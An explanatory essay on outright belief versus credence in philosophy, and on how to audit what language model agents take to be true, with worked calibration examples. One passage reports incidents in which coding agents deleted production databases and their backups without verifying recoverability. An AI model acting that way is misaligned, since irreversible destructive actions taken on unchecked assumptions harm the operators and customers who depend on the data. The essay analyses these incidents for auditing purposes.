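# Belief as a default to reason from a proposition, and how it differs from degree of confidence in AI systems

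## Belief, confidence and calibration: what is to be audited

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. A person who believes that the shop is still open walks to it without first planning for a locked door. Philosophers describe belief in two ways. Outright belief is all or nothing: a person believes a proposition (a claim that is either true or false), disbelieves it, or withholds judgement. Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, which a number from 0 to 1 can express. Both ways of describing belief now appear in work on AI systems, where engineers, users and safety researchers want to know what a system takes to be true before it acts.

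### Outright belief and credence

A person can believe two propositions outright and have a different credence in each. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson (2020) believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and that it will be sunny tomorrow, with credences of about 0.9999 and 0.9. Asked whether London is in England and whether Bern is in Switzerland, Keefe (2024) answers yes to both but is a little more confident about London.

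Outright belief and credence play different roles in reasoning, so credence is not just a more precise measure of the same attitude. According to *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, by the philosopher Julia Staffel, someone who relies on an outright belief takes the proposition for granted and rules out its being false, while someone who reasons with a high credence still allows for that possibility, however small.

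The usual example is a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. A ticket holder should have a credence of 0.99 that their ticket will lose. Yet few holders throw the ticket away before the draw, and many philosophers think a holder should not believe outright that it will lose. Jackson, in *Belief and Credence*, is also about 99 per cent confident that her car is in the parking lot, but she simply believes that it is there. She would walk to the lot without considering what to do if the car were gone. She takes the car's location for granted, but not a ticket's losing, although the confidence is about the same in both cases.

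Jackson's survey also includes a case that doesn't involve a game of chance, taken from the philosopher Lara Buchak. A phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were sitting. Suppose men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, and we know nothing else about either person. The credence that Jake took it should then be 10/11, or about 0.91. Many people still think it would be wrong to believe he did it, because none of the evidence is about him in particular.

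Not every philosopher accepts these verdicts. Those who hold that belief is just confidence above some level have replies to the lottery case, though the replies have problems of their own. An audit requires only that belief and confidence could diverge, because a test designed on the assumption that they never do could not detect a divergence.

### Models, agents and reasoning traces

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1, as credences do, but they are probabilities of words. The same fact can be put into many different words, so these probabilities don't directly give the model's credence in that fact.

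A language model agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools or commands. It reads the state of its environment, writes text, issues a command, reads the result and continues. Many current models write a reasoning trace between reading and acting, which is the text in which they work towards an answer or an action. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model outputs a reasoning trace, an answer, and then its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Such an estimate, stated in words or digits on request, is the model's verbal confidence.

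A trace need not be a transcript of the computation that produces the action, and neither a trace nor a direct answer is enough to establish what the action depends on. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, through a text maze with walls, a key and a locked door. They describe three moves in which the agent walked into a wall, although the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when they asked it separately about the same position. These cases show that a model can give the right answer about a proposition and still produce an action that fits its negation. Because the three cases were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how common this is.

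### Calibration and two ways to score it

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the propositions turn out true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration is perfect when, for every probability p, a fraction p of the propositions given that probability are true.

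Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.8 to a single proposition that turns out false has not shown bad calibration, since one in five propositions assigned that probability should be false.

Two forecasters each state the probability that each of ten backups is complete. One gives some backups a high probability and others a low one. The other cannot tell the backups apart but knows that about 70% are usually complete, and so gives each one 0.7. A full check later finds that seven of the ten are complete.

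| Forecaster | Stated probability | Backups | Complete | Share complete | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.9 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Sorting | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Constant | 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 2.10 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, puts forecasts with similar probabilities into bins. In each bin it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of propositions that came true, ignoring the sign, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts:

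ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |share true in bin − average stated probability in bin|

This gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08 for the sorting forecaster and 0, a perfect score, for the constant forecaster.

That result should look odd, because the constant forecaster doesn't help anyone decide which backup to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the same case to separate calibration from accuracy. A model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its figures which answers are right. They also warn that the ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of the sorting forecaster's figures in the table are put into one wide bin, the average stated probability is 0.66 against a share of 0.70, so the ECE drops from 0.08 to 0.04 although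 no forecast has changed. The four figures of 0.3, which were slightly too high, offset part of the shortfall in the six figures of 0.9.

The Brier score needs no bins. Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, take the difference between the stated probability and that outcome, square it, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. The sorting forecaster scores (0.06 + 0.76) ÷ 10 = 0.082 and the constant forecaster 2.10 ÷ 10 = 0.21, which reverses their ranking under the ECE. According to *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), the ECE measures only calibration, while the Brier score also penalises a failure to separate correct from incorrect predictions.

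Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau because forecasters were tempted to "hedge", that is, to forecast something other than what they expected in order to do well on the scale then in use. His formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. The ten actual forecasts in his example score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 0.3 each time would have scored 0.42. That is 0.21 in modern units, the same as the constant forecaster's score above.

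Squaring the error removes the temptation to announce a figure other than one's credence. Suppose a forecaster has credence q and announces p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by announcing their actual credence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The incentive depends on the forecaster having a credence and wanting a good score, and whether a language model meets either condition is a separate question.

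The Brier score measures more than calibration, so a better score need not mean better calibration, and rankings based on it need some care. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models, all since overtaken by newer ones, for an answer and a probability on 200 multiple-choice questions. They conclude that the best calibrated model was Claude Opus 4.6, not the most accurate one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But both models have a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimal places. Their finding that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875 is more reliable. A model would get that score by guessing at random among four options and giving a probability of 25 per cent each time.

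An auditor can seldom look up a model's calibration score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration score.

### The backup example

An agent is freeing space on a company's servers. It finds an old copy of the customer database and a new backup from the night before, and it is about to delete the old copy. It is relying on the proposition that the new backup is complete, meaning every record in the database is also in the backup. There is some evidence for this, since the backup job ended without an error and the file is about the expected size, but nobody has tried to restore the database from it.

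The situation is ordinary, and agents have caused damage in similar ones. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental firms, together with its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage among the consequences. The founder, Jer Crane, explained in ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* that he had not known the backups were on the same storage volume as the database. The newest copy he could recover was three months old. In October an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of Swedish television. The backup system had failed there too, and the broadcaster blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

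When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it produced the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying", which Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* reprints. The model generated this text afterwards, in answer to a reproachful question, so it is poor evidence of the system's state at the moment of deletion, including anything the agent believed. The deletion itself is not much better evidence. The log would show the same command whether the agent deleted the old copy because it took the backup's completeness for granted, because it put the chance of a gap at 2 per cent and judged the risk acceptable, or because nothing in its processing concerned the backup at all.

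To tell such agents apart, an auditor has to put four questions about the one proposition:

1. How confident is the agent that the new backup is complete?
2. Is that confidence calibrated?
3. Does the agent reason as if the backup were complete?
4. Would it stop doing so if an error were costly?

Suppose the agent, when asked, gives a probability of 0.98 that the backup is complete. This is its confidence, or at least its verbal confidence. To learn whether that confidence is calibrated, the auditor must check many other backups to which the agent also assigned a probability. If only 80 in 100 of those rated at 0.98 prove complete, the agent is badly overconfident, but that doesn't change the confidence it reported for this backup.

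Suppose the calibration is excellent, and a second agent gives exactly the same figures for the same backups. The first agent plans the night's work with no branch for a faulty backup. It deletes the old copy, reports the space as free and schedules a migration that would need the backup if anything went wrong. The second agent allows for the 2 per cent chance of a fault, compares deleting now with deleting after a trial restore, and keeps a way to recover. Only the first agent treats the proposition as true in the sense used by Ross and Schroeder (2011) in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, meaning that it evaluates its options by the same procedure it would use on the supposition that the backup is complete. No calibration score can capture this difference. The ECE and the Brier score are calculated only from a probability and an outcome for each proposition, and these are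 the same for both agents.

The question about harmful errors distinguishes agents that otherwise seem to reason alike. On a routine night, two agents may both assume that the backup is complete. Then they learn from a note in the task that the old copy holds the only other record of customers' bookings. One agent now runs a trial restore before deleting the old copy, and the other deletes it as before. On the reasoning disposition account, which Ross and Schroeder defend, the first agent's response is a normal part of believing. The agent keeps its default, but the salient harm a mistake could do overrides it on this occasion. An auditor would also want to know whether the agent's stated probability changed. If it fell from 0.98 to 0.7 when the note appeared, the agent's caution may come from a drop in confidence, which would be strange because the note contains no evidence about whether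 the backup is complete.

Before measuring anything, an auditor must decide what would count as believing the proposition, both on the account that makes belief a default in reasoning and on the rival accounts that make it a level of confidence. The auditor must also ask whether a language model can have either attitude. The next step is to measure the agent's confidence, because the later tests have to hold it fixed or at least keep track of it. The auditor then tests whether the agent uses the proposition in its reasoning, and after that makes the consequences of error more serious while leaving the evidence unchanged. Agents that run for many steps need a further check, because a proposition that enters the plan early can affect commands issued hours later, when it no longer appears in the trace. Finally, the auditor scores each of the four questions separately.

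## The account of belief as a default that high costs override

Ross and Schroeder came to the reasoning disposition account through a puzzle about knowledge. A person can seem to gain or lose knowledge when the stakes of being wrong change, even though her evidence stays the same. On their account, belief involves a default to reason from a proposition, which salient high stakes can override.

### The sandwich cases

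Hannah has made three sandwiches and put them in the fridge. She tells Sarah that the peanut butter sandwich is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right, and she leaves. In the case that Ross and Schroeder call Low, Sarah's guest is Almira, who has no allergies and asks for almond butter. Sarah offers her the sandwich on the right and tells her that it is almond butter.

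In High, the guest is Sarah's nephew Algernon, who would die if he ate peanut butter. Almond butter is safe for him, and he likes it slightly better than tuna. Sarah can recognise the tuna sandwich by looking, but she can't tell the two nut butters apart, so she gives him the tuna.

Sarah acts sensibly both times. It is natural to say that in Low she knows the sandwich on the right is almond butter, and that in High she doesn't, because it might be peanut butter. Yet her evidence, Hannah's word, is the same in both cases. If it gives her a credence of 0.99 each time, the sandwich on the right is the better choice for Algernon only when his death would be less than 99 times as bad as having to settle for tuna.

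Pragmatic encroachment on knowledge is the idea that what a person knows can depend on practical matters such as the consequences of error. Some philosophers, including Keith DeRose and Stewart Cohen, explain cases like these by saying that the standard for using the word "know" varies with context. Ross and Schroeder assume for the sake of argument that encroachment is real, and ask what belief must be like to produce it. Several philosophers had answered that belief is confidence above a level that rises with the stakes. Ross and Schroeder give four arguments against that answer and base their own account on how people reason instead of how confident they are.

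### Treating as true

Renzo has a rented DVD that is due back at a shop on Canal Street in twenty minutes. The Canal St. Express costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but is as likely as not to miss out Canal Street, and then he will be late and pay a $5 fine. He compares the two trains like this:

| | Broadway train stops (0.5) | Broadway train doesn't stop (0.5) | Expected cost |
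|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Broadway train | $2 | $7 | $4.50 |
| Take the Canal St. Express | $3 | $3 | $3.00 |

He takes the Express. The table has only two columns because Renzo considers only one uncertainty, though he can't be certain of the rest. The Broadway fare may have gone up, the train may stop and still be late, or somebody may rob him on the way. By leaving these possibilities out, Renzo treats it as true that the Broadway train will cost him exactly $2 if it stops. In such a table, a person treats a proposition as true when it holds in every column.

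Now suppose Renzo also thinks about the ticket scanner. Whichever train he takes, there is a 0.0001 chance that it will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another.

| | Accepted, stops (0.49995) | Accepted, doesn't stop (0.49995) | Rejected, stops (0.00005) | Rejected, doesn't stop (0.00005) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Broadway train | $2 | $7 | $4 | $9 | $4.5002 |
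| Take the Canal St. Express | $3 | $3 | $6 | $6 | $3.0003 |

The Express is still the better choice. Including the scanner in the calculation changed the difference between the trains by a hundredth of a cent, and an observer would see the man board the same train either way. But he treated it as true that the scanner would accept his ticket when he used two columns, and as very probable when he used four.

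In both versions Renzo acts as if the scanner will accept his ticket, which for Ross and Schroeder means he does what would be best if the scanner will accept it. Acting as if a proposition is true depends on which option a person takes, so she can do it whether or not she treats the proposition as true in the reasoning that leads her to that option.

Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, gives a similar pair of cases, although he disagrees with Ross and Schroeder about high stakes. Sully and Mack are baseball fans who are each offered a choice of two free bets. One pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year. The other pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004, which was the Red Sox. Sully takes it as given that they won in 2004, sees that the $60 bet can't do worse than the $50 one, and picks it. Mack wonders whether it was 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely,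 and picks the same bet. Weatherson thinks these are very different psychological processes, and doesn't think either is a rough version of the other.

People also treat propositions as true when forming opinions. Ross and Schroeder describe Rainer, who wants to know how likely it is to rain during a game between the Los Angeles Dodgers and the Seattle Mariners. He doesn't know which team is at home, so he averages the chances of rain in the two cities, weighted by how likely each is to host the game. In doing so, he treats it as true that the game will take place in one of the two cities, though he can't be completely certain of that.

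### Why the default must be automatic, and why it must give way

Renzo could keep adding columns, but each further yes-or-no possibility doubles their number. Ten more would turn the two columns of his first table into 2,048, too many to fill in before the shop closes. Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, accepted that uncertain consequences have to "play the role of sure consequences" in any decision a person can work through. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people with limited cognitive resources must treat some uncertain propositions as true.

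People must sometimes treat uncertain propositions as true automatically, without first asking whether they should. Deciding case by case which propositions to treat this way would itself take reasoning. If a person takes shortcuts in that reasoning, she needs more reasoning to decide whether those shortcuts are safe, and so on without end. If she takes no shortcuts, she has to consider every relevant possibility, which is more than she can manage.

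A tendency that nothing could stop would be dangerous, however, because it would lead Sarah to give Algernon the sandwich on the right. People need a default, a disposition that operates unless something interferes. Ross and Schroeder think that people have such defaults. When the bad consequences of a mistake are "particularly salient", they override the default, and the person falls back on her credence and treats the proposition as merely probable. Ross and Schroeder propose that beliefs consist in, or at least involve, these defaults.

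The argument gives good reason to think that people have defaults of this kind. The claim that these defaults are part of belief is a further hypothesis, which must be justified by what it explains. The argument also starts from human limits, so whether it applies to machines is a separate question.

### How costs can override a default without removing it

A fragile vase in bubble wrap is still fragile, even though the wrap keeps it from breaking. Philosophers say that the wrap masks the vase's disposition to break. Wimmer (2021), in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, uses this example to explain what Ross and Schroeder mean by an override, before arguing against their account. On that account, Sarah can still believe, in High, that the sandwich on the right is almond butter. The danger to Algernon keeps her from relying on the belief, as the wrap keeps the vase from breaking.

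Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, uses his own name as an example. He would refuse to bet his life against a penny that his name is Mark, but he still believes it is. When he gets a party invitation addressed to Mark, he decides whether to go without considering how embarrassing it would be to arrive and learn that his name is something else.

If high stakes removed the belief instead, the person would have to form it again once the danger had passed. Ross and Schroeder argue that this would waste effort, since an override gives the same protection and leaves the belief ready for use. Schroeder adds that a person who loses and regains a belief in this way can also lose money. For example, Sam is riding a Ferris wheel, with a steady credence of 0.98 that her seatbelt would hold her if she leaned out. She believes this at the bottom, where she could fall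 only four feet, but loses the belief at the top, where a fall would kill her.

At the top, Sam will pay 2 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the belt would not hold. Back at the bottom, she takes it for granted that the belt would hold, so she will pay 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it would hold. She has spent $1.01 on two tickets that are together worth exactly $1. If she had kept the belief at the top and only declined to lean out, she would have had no reason to buy the first ticket, unless the danger also overrode her default for a two-cent bet.

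Some evidence suggests that people keep their beliefs when the stakes change. Schroeder cites the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who found that people tend to hold on to a belief once they have formed it, even in a situation where others would not form it. Kruglanski calls this "seizing and freezing".

In a 2016 paper, Weatherson counts the idea of a masked belief against the account. He discusses Ross and Schroeder's example of Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if it is and dies if it isn't, and she refuses. If she still believes that steel is stronger, she should conclude that taking the bet will win her a penny and lose her nothing. She wants the penny, yet she is rational to refuse. Weatherson thinks that an attitude so detached from action is no longer recognisable as belief. He prefers to say that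 Stella stops believing while she faces the bet.

Ross and Schroeder could answer that the conclusion "I will win a penny and lose nothing" is one more belief, and that the same salient cost overrides the default to reason from it. Stella then reasons from her credences, which make refusing the bet the right choice. On this answer she isn't incoherent, but her belief doesn't guide her in the decision that most depends on it. Weatherson's alternative also has a problem, since merely offering Stella a bet would end her belief about steel without giving her any evidence about steel.

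In *Belief*, Weatherson is more tentative. He describes a stubborn man, Stubbie, who takes it for granted that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415 until the shock of playing for $50,000 makes him reconsider. In Stubbie's case, high stakes cause a change of mind in the ordinary way. Weatherson thinks most people move from treating a claim as true to treating it as probable at predictable points, without any shock, and can easily move back. He takes this as a sign that for them the change of stakes itself amounts to a change of belief, though he is much less confident of this than of most claims in the book.

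But an override would produce the same predictable and reversible switching. If someone grows cautious when the stakes rise and relaxes when they fall, her behaviour fits both an override and the temporary loss of belief that Weatherson describes. The two descriptions may differ in little more than what they call belief. Her behaviour does count against a lasting change of mind, because then she would stay cautious after the stakes fell. An auditor can check for a lasting change by lowering the stakes again.

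### Quirin and the levels of credence

Ross and Schroeder argue that the disposition to treat a proposition as true is not simply a high credence, even though people mostly take for granted the things they are most confident of. They imagine a man called Quirin, who is disposed to treat a proposition as true when his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999. When his credence is higher than that but still below 1, he is disposed to treat the proposition only as extremely probable.

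Suppose that Quirin believes a proposition in which his credence is 0.995. If believing is having a credence above some threshold, his threshold is below 0.995. If his credence rises to 0.9999999, he still believes the proposition on this account, but he is no longer disposed to treat it as true. So if believing is having a credence above a threshold, it can't essentially involve this disposition.

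The same reasoning applies to any definition of belief in terms of credences and preferences. If the definition allows a credence below 1, someone could meet it while treating the proposition only as probable. If it requires a credence of exactly 1, the believer has no doubt to take into account, and so would treat the proposition as true however high the stakes.

Nobody reasons like Quirin, but that doesn't undermine the argument, which concerns what belief is rather than what usually accompanies it. Its weakness is that it only forces a choice between a threshold account and the view that the disposition is essential to belief. A defender of a threshold account can accept everything about Quirin and reject that view.

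The Renzo who worries about the scanner is harder to dismiss, because people do sometimes reason like that. He is almost certain that the scanner will accept his ticket, and he acts as if it will, yet he keeps the other possibility open throughout. In his 2016 paper Weatherson, who had earlier reduced belief to credences and preferences, agrees that such a person doesn't believe the scanner will accept the ticket. He writes that belief depends on whether a column is in the decision table at all, not on whether its probability is 0.98 or 0.97. He admits that this may mean giving up his reduction. Because it comes from a rival, this concession supports Ross and Schroeder better than Quirin does.

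### From belief to knowledge

Ross and Schroeder use their account to derive what they call the Knowledge Action Principle. Under this principle, a person does not know a proposition if, in her situation, she could not rationally act as if it were true.

The derivation needs one further assumption, about attitudes that are occurrent, which means active at the moment and not just stored. Suppose that having an attitude essentially involves being disposed to do something in a certain situation. Then a person is justified in having the attitude occurrently in that situation only if it would be rational for her to do that thing. If preferring tea to coffee essentially involves being disposed to choose tea, for example, nobody is justified in actively preferring tea when choosing it would be irrational. With p standing for any proposition, the steps are these:

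1. Where it matters whether p is true, believing p essentially involves being disposed to treat p as true in one's reasoning. This is the reasoning disposition account.
2. So where it matters whether p is true, a person is justified in occurrently believing p only if she can rationally treat p as true.
3. Anyone who knows p is justified in occurrently believing it.
4. If a person can rationally treat p as true, she can rationally act as if p.
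5. So where it matters whether p is true, anyone who knows p can rationally act as if p.
6. If a person can't rationally act as if p, then her best option differs from what would be best on the supposition that p, and so it matters whether p is true.
7. So if a person can't rationally act as if p, she doesn't know p.

In High, Sarah can't rationally act as if the sandwich on the right is almond butter, so she doesn't know that it is. In Low she can, so her knowing it is consistent with the principle. Her credence is the same in both cases, and the derivation doesn't require it to change.

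This result fits slightly oddly with the idea of an override. In High, it is rational for Sarah to keep her belief about the sandwich, but that belief isn't knowledge, even if it is true and Hannah is perfectly reliable. Ross and Schroeder can say this because they distinguish having a belief from occurrently believing. Sarah may keep the stored belief, but she isn't justified in using it to reason about Algernon's lunch.

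Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, makes a similar distinction but doesn't draw the conclusion about knowledge. In Fogal's example, a traveller whose career depends on reaching Foxboro overhears someone say that the train stops there. Fogal thinks it is fine for the traveller to believe this, but not to take it for granted in that situation without checking. On this view, high stakes raise the amount of justification a person needs to rely on a belief unchecked, but not the amount needed to hold it.

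In 2017, Schroeder also moved some way from the original cases, arguing that a single high-stakes occasion will rarely make it irrational to form a belief, because the believer can plan to override it on that occasion. He is willing to give up the usual one-off examples of encroachment on rational belief and rely instead on persistent costs. For instance, someone who wrongly believes they aren't allergic to penicillin runs a risk every time a doctor prescribes an antibiotic.

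An auditor doesn't have to settle any of this. Someone who rejects the Knowledge Action Principle must reject some premise of its derivation, but that premise could be the assumption about occurrent attitudes or the link between knowledge and justification. The account of belief could still be correct even if either of these is false.

### Wimmer's counterexamples

Wimmer argues against the claim that anyone who believes a proposition must be disposed to treat it as true in their reasoning. He takes the claim to cover every possible believer, so a single possible exception would refute it. He offers different exceptions for different readings of "in their reasoning".

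On the most natural reading, treating a proposition as true is part of an episode of reasoning. Someone disposed to treat a proposition as true in this way is therefore disposed to reason, just as someone disposed to swim as part of competing for a gold medal is disposed to compete for one.

Wimmer then describes Numan, a creature much like a human, except that separate parts of her brain handle memory, perception, speech and reasoning. A surgeon removes the part that handles reasoning. This removes Numan's disposition to reason rather than merely masking it, because the basis of the disposition is gone. She can still remember what she knew before the operation, say it when asked, and feel surprise if it seems to be false. Wimmer finds it hard to deny that she still believes it.

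A defender might read the claim as the conditional that if the believer reasons, she treats the proposition as true. In the weakest logical sense, this conditional is true of anything that never reasons. Numan is then no exception to the claim, but a stone also has the disposition, so having it can't explain anything about belief.

If the conditional must instead hold in every possible situation, it fails for John, an ordinary man with an ordinary belief. John might face high stakes and treat the proposition as merely likely, or he might be so stressed or sleepy that it doesn't come to mind. Adding "and John still believes it" to the conditional doesn't help, since he believes it in all of these situations.

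To test the reading on which the conditional need only hold in the nearest or most normal situations, Wimmer imagines a sleeper who falsely believes that Liège is in France. A tiny wizard inside the sleeper corrects any false belief whenever the sleeper is about to reason, so the sleeper has the belief but would never reason from it. A wizard would not usually count as normal, but Wimmer points out that he could in a fantasy novel.

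One could also drop the words "in their reasoning" and say that a believer is disposed to treat the proposition as a premise. This might be like writing the first line of a proof, which a person can do without deriving anything from it. Wimmer replies that the surgeon could have removed this capacity too, and that Numan would have no use for it anyway.

Wimmer concedes that most of these cases are unusual. They refute the claim that all possible believers have the disposition, but most don't bear on the weaker claim that believers in worlds like this one have it. He leaves open whether the weaker claim is true.

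John is the exception, because nothing about him is unusual. But his case counts only against a disposition that must always operate, and Ross and Schroeder call theirs defeasible. It is still fair to ask them which conditions defeat the default, because if anything that stops it qualifies, no behaviour could ever count as evidence that someone lacks a belief.

Ross and Schroeder say that salient costs can override the default, and Wimmer mentions the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's suggestion that surprising implications can too. Sleepiness seems different, since it keeps the belief from coming to mind. An auditor would need to list the factors that can override the default before the test, or any failure to use a proposition could be counted as an override.

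Numan's case needs a different reply. Ross and Schroeder describe the disposition as part of the functional role of belief, and a thing can have a function it currently can't perform. A stopped heart, for example, is still a heart, and cardiac arrest doesn't refute the claim that hearts pump blood. On this reply, the account describes what belief does in a believer who is working normally, so Numan's operation is not a problem for it.

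The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from Quirin, who is at least as unusual as Numan. If strange possible believers don't count against Ross and Schroeder's account, they don't count against threshold accounts either, and a defender of threshold accounts can say that a high enough credence gives normal believers the disposition. The derivation of the Knowledge Action Principle would also need to change, since its first step is the claim that belief essentially involves the disposition. The case for Ross and Schroeder's account would then rest mainly on ordinary examples, such as Renzo's two ways of choosing a train, or the lottery ticket and the parked car, where people are about equally confident but reason differently.

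### Salient costs and real costs

Ross and Schroeder say that costs override the default when they are salient, which depends on what the person notices. But what she should do depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is, given her evidence. If Sarah knows about Algernon's allergy but it slips her mind, she will rely on Hannah's word and may kill him. If a warning label makes a trivial risk vivid, she may stop to check something not worth checking.

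The argument from limited resources makes it unlikely that the actual harm of a mistake directly overrides the default. To find out whether the expected harm is high enough, a person would have to consider the possibility that the proposition is false, and the default exists to spare her that work. So the override has to depend on some signal of danger that takes little effort to detect, and such signals sometimes fail.

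Schroeder uses the term back-up mechanisms for what stops people from relying on a belief when the stakes are high. He says these mechanisms are likely to fail when a possible loss is large enough to change what it is rational to do but too small to trigger them. Suppose someone is 98 per cent confident that a shop is open. Phoning first takes one minute, and a wasted trip takes 100. Setting out without phoning wastes an average of two minutes, so it is better to phone. But a wasted trip isn't alarming, and a person who believes that the shop is open will probably just go.

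Treating a proposition as a default can also discourage checking it. In Schroeder's version of the account, a believer relies on the proposition even when considering whether to look into it again, so the usual answer is "no, since p". An agent that takes a backup to be complete may see no point in a trial restore, because it expects a restore only to confirm what it already takes for granted. The agent then overlooks the consequences of an error unless something else brings them to its attention.

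For this reason, a test of the override has to vary both how much harm a mistake would do and how prominently the task mentions that harm. An agent that deletes the only good copy of a database after a passing reference to customers' bookings may have the right default but be poor at recognizing danger. That would be a serious fault, but it wouldn't show that the agent lacked the belief or couldn't override it.

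### Belief and acceptance

People also take propositions for granted without believing them. A defence lawyer builds a case on her client's innocence whatever she privately thinks. A family planning to build a house may assume that every supplier will charge the highest price quoted, because running out of money halfway would be worse than budgeting too much. The philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen call this attitude acceptance, and both distinguish it from belief. A person can decide for practical reasons to accept something, and can stop when it has served its purpose. Belief responds to evidence, is not normally chosen, and carries over from one task to the next.

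Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance is awkward for the reasoning disposition account. He defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. By those definitions, Ross and Schroeder could seem to have described acceptance. Their best answer is that their default is automatic, while acceptance is a policy that a person adopts. A lawyer who accepts a premise for a case has to keep reminding herself that she is assuming it, and she stops assuming it when she goes home.

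The philosopher Keith Frankish holds that a person believes something outright if she is confident that she has adopted a policy of using it as a premise and strongly wants to keep to that policy. Ross and Schroeder object that someone could rationally meet both conditions while being certain that the premise is false. The lawyer might be such a person, and it would be strange to say that she believes her client is innocent.

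Fogal reports a more recent account by Soter, on which acceptance works by "gating" a belief. The person keeps the belief but deliberately blocks its usual effects on her thought and action and reasons from something else, as people do when they lie or think through a hypothetical case. Fogal applies the idea to high stakes, so the traveller to Foxboro should gate the belief about the train and go and check. Gating resembles an override because the belief survives but stops guiding action. However, a person gates a belief on purpose, whereas Schroeder describes one disposition masking another, which needs no decision.

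The distinction matters for any test of a language model agent, because operators often tell agents what to assume. If the instructions include "assume the new backup is complete", the agent may plan every step on that basis, and its reasoning will look just like that of an agent that believes it. An auditor can tell the two apart by removing the instruction, or by asking for a decision that the instruction doesn't cover, such as whether to tell a customer that the bookings are safe.

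## Accounts that define belief by degree of confidence

On a simpler account, which involves no default, to believe a proposition is just to have a high enough credence in it. Philosophers call the version with a fixed threshold the Lockean view, after John Locke, who held that assent comes in degrees and should match the evidence.

Everyday explanations give this view some support. In *Great Expectations*, Ganson observes that people can often replace "believes" with "is highly confident" without loss. For example, we can say that Snow White keeps up hope because she believes her prince will come, or because she is highly confident that he will. Belief and confidence also tend to rise together. Ganson began the night of the 2016 US presidential election with little expectation that Hillary Clinton would lose. Ganson's confidence changed gradually, and by the end of the night she believed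 it outright.

The view is also simpler than one that posits separate mental systems for belief and confidence. Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, sees no evidence that the mind represents things as true with one system and as probable with another. He argues that two such systems should be able to vary independently, and he finds such variation hard to imagine.

### A fixed threshold

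Suppose the threshold is 0.95. Someone whose credence rises from 0.949 to 0.951 gains a belief, but an equal rise from 0.939 to 0.941 doesn't produce one. Any other number would look just as arbitrary. Defenders usually answer that "believes" has a vague boundary, as "tall" does. Weatherson replies that on most theories of vagueness there is still some number at which belief begins, even if nothing settles which number it is. This objection doesn't seem decisive, since nobody concludes from the vagueness of "tall" that tallness isn't a matter of height. But it does show that defenders of a threshold account need to explain why crossing the threshold matters.

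The 100-ticket lottery is a more serious problem. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, someone with a credence of 0.99 that each ticket will lose believes of every ticket that it will lose. She also believes that one will win, and these 101 beliefs can't all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it arises for any threshold t below 1 when the lottery has more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. At a threshold of 0.999, that means more than 1,000 tickets.

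A defender can accept the result and explain why the holder keeps her ticket. Keeping it costs nothing and it has some chance of winning, so keeping it doesn't show that she lacks the belief. This is a fair reply about the ticket, but the holder still has beliefs that she can see are inconsistent.

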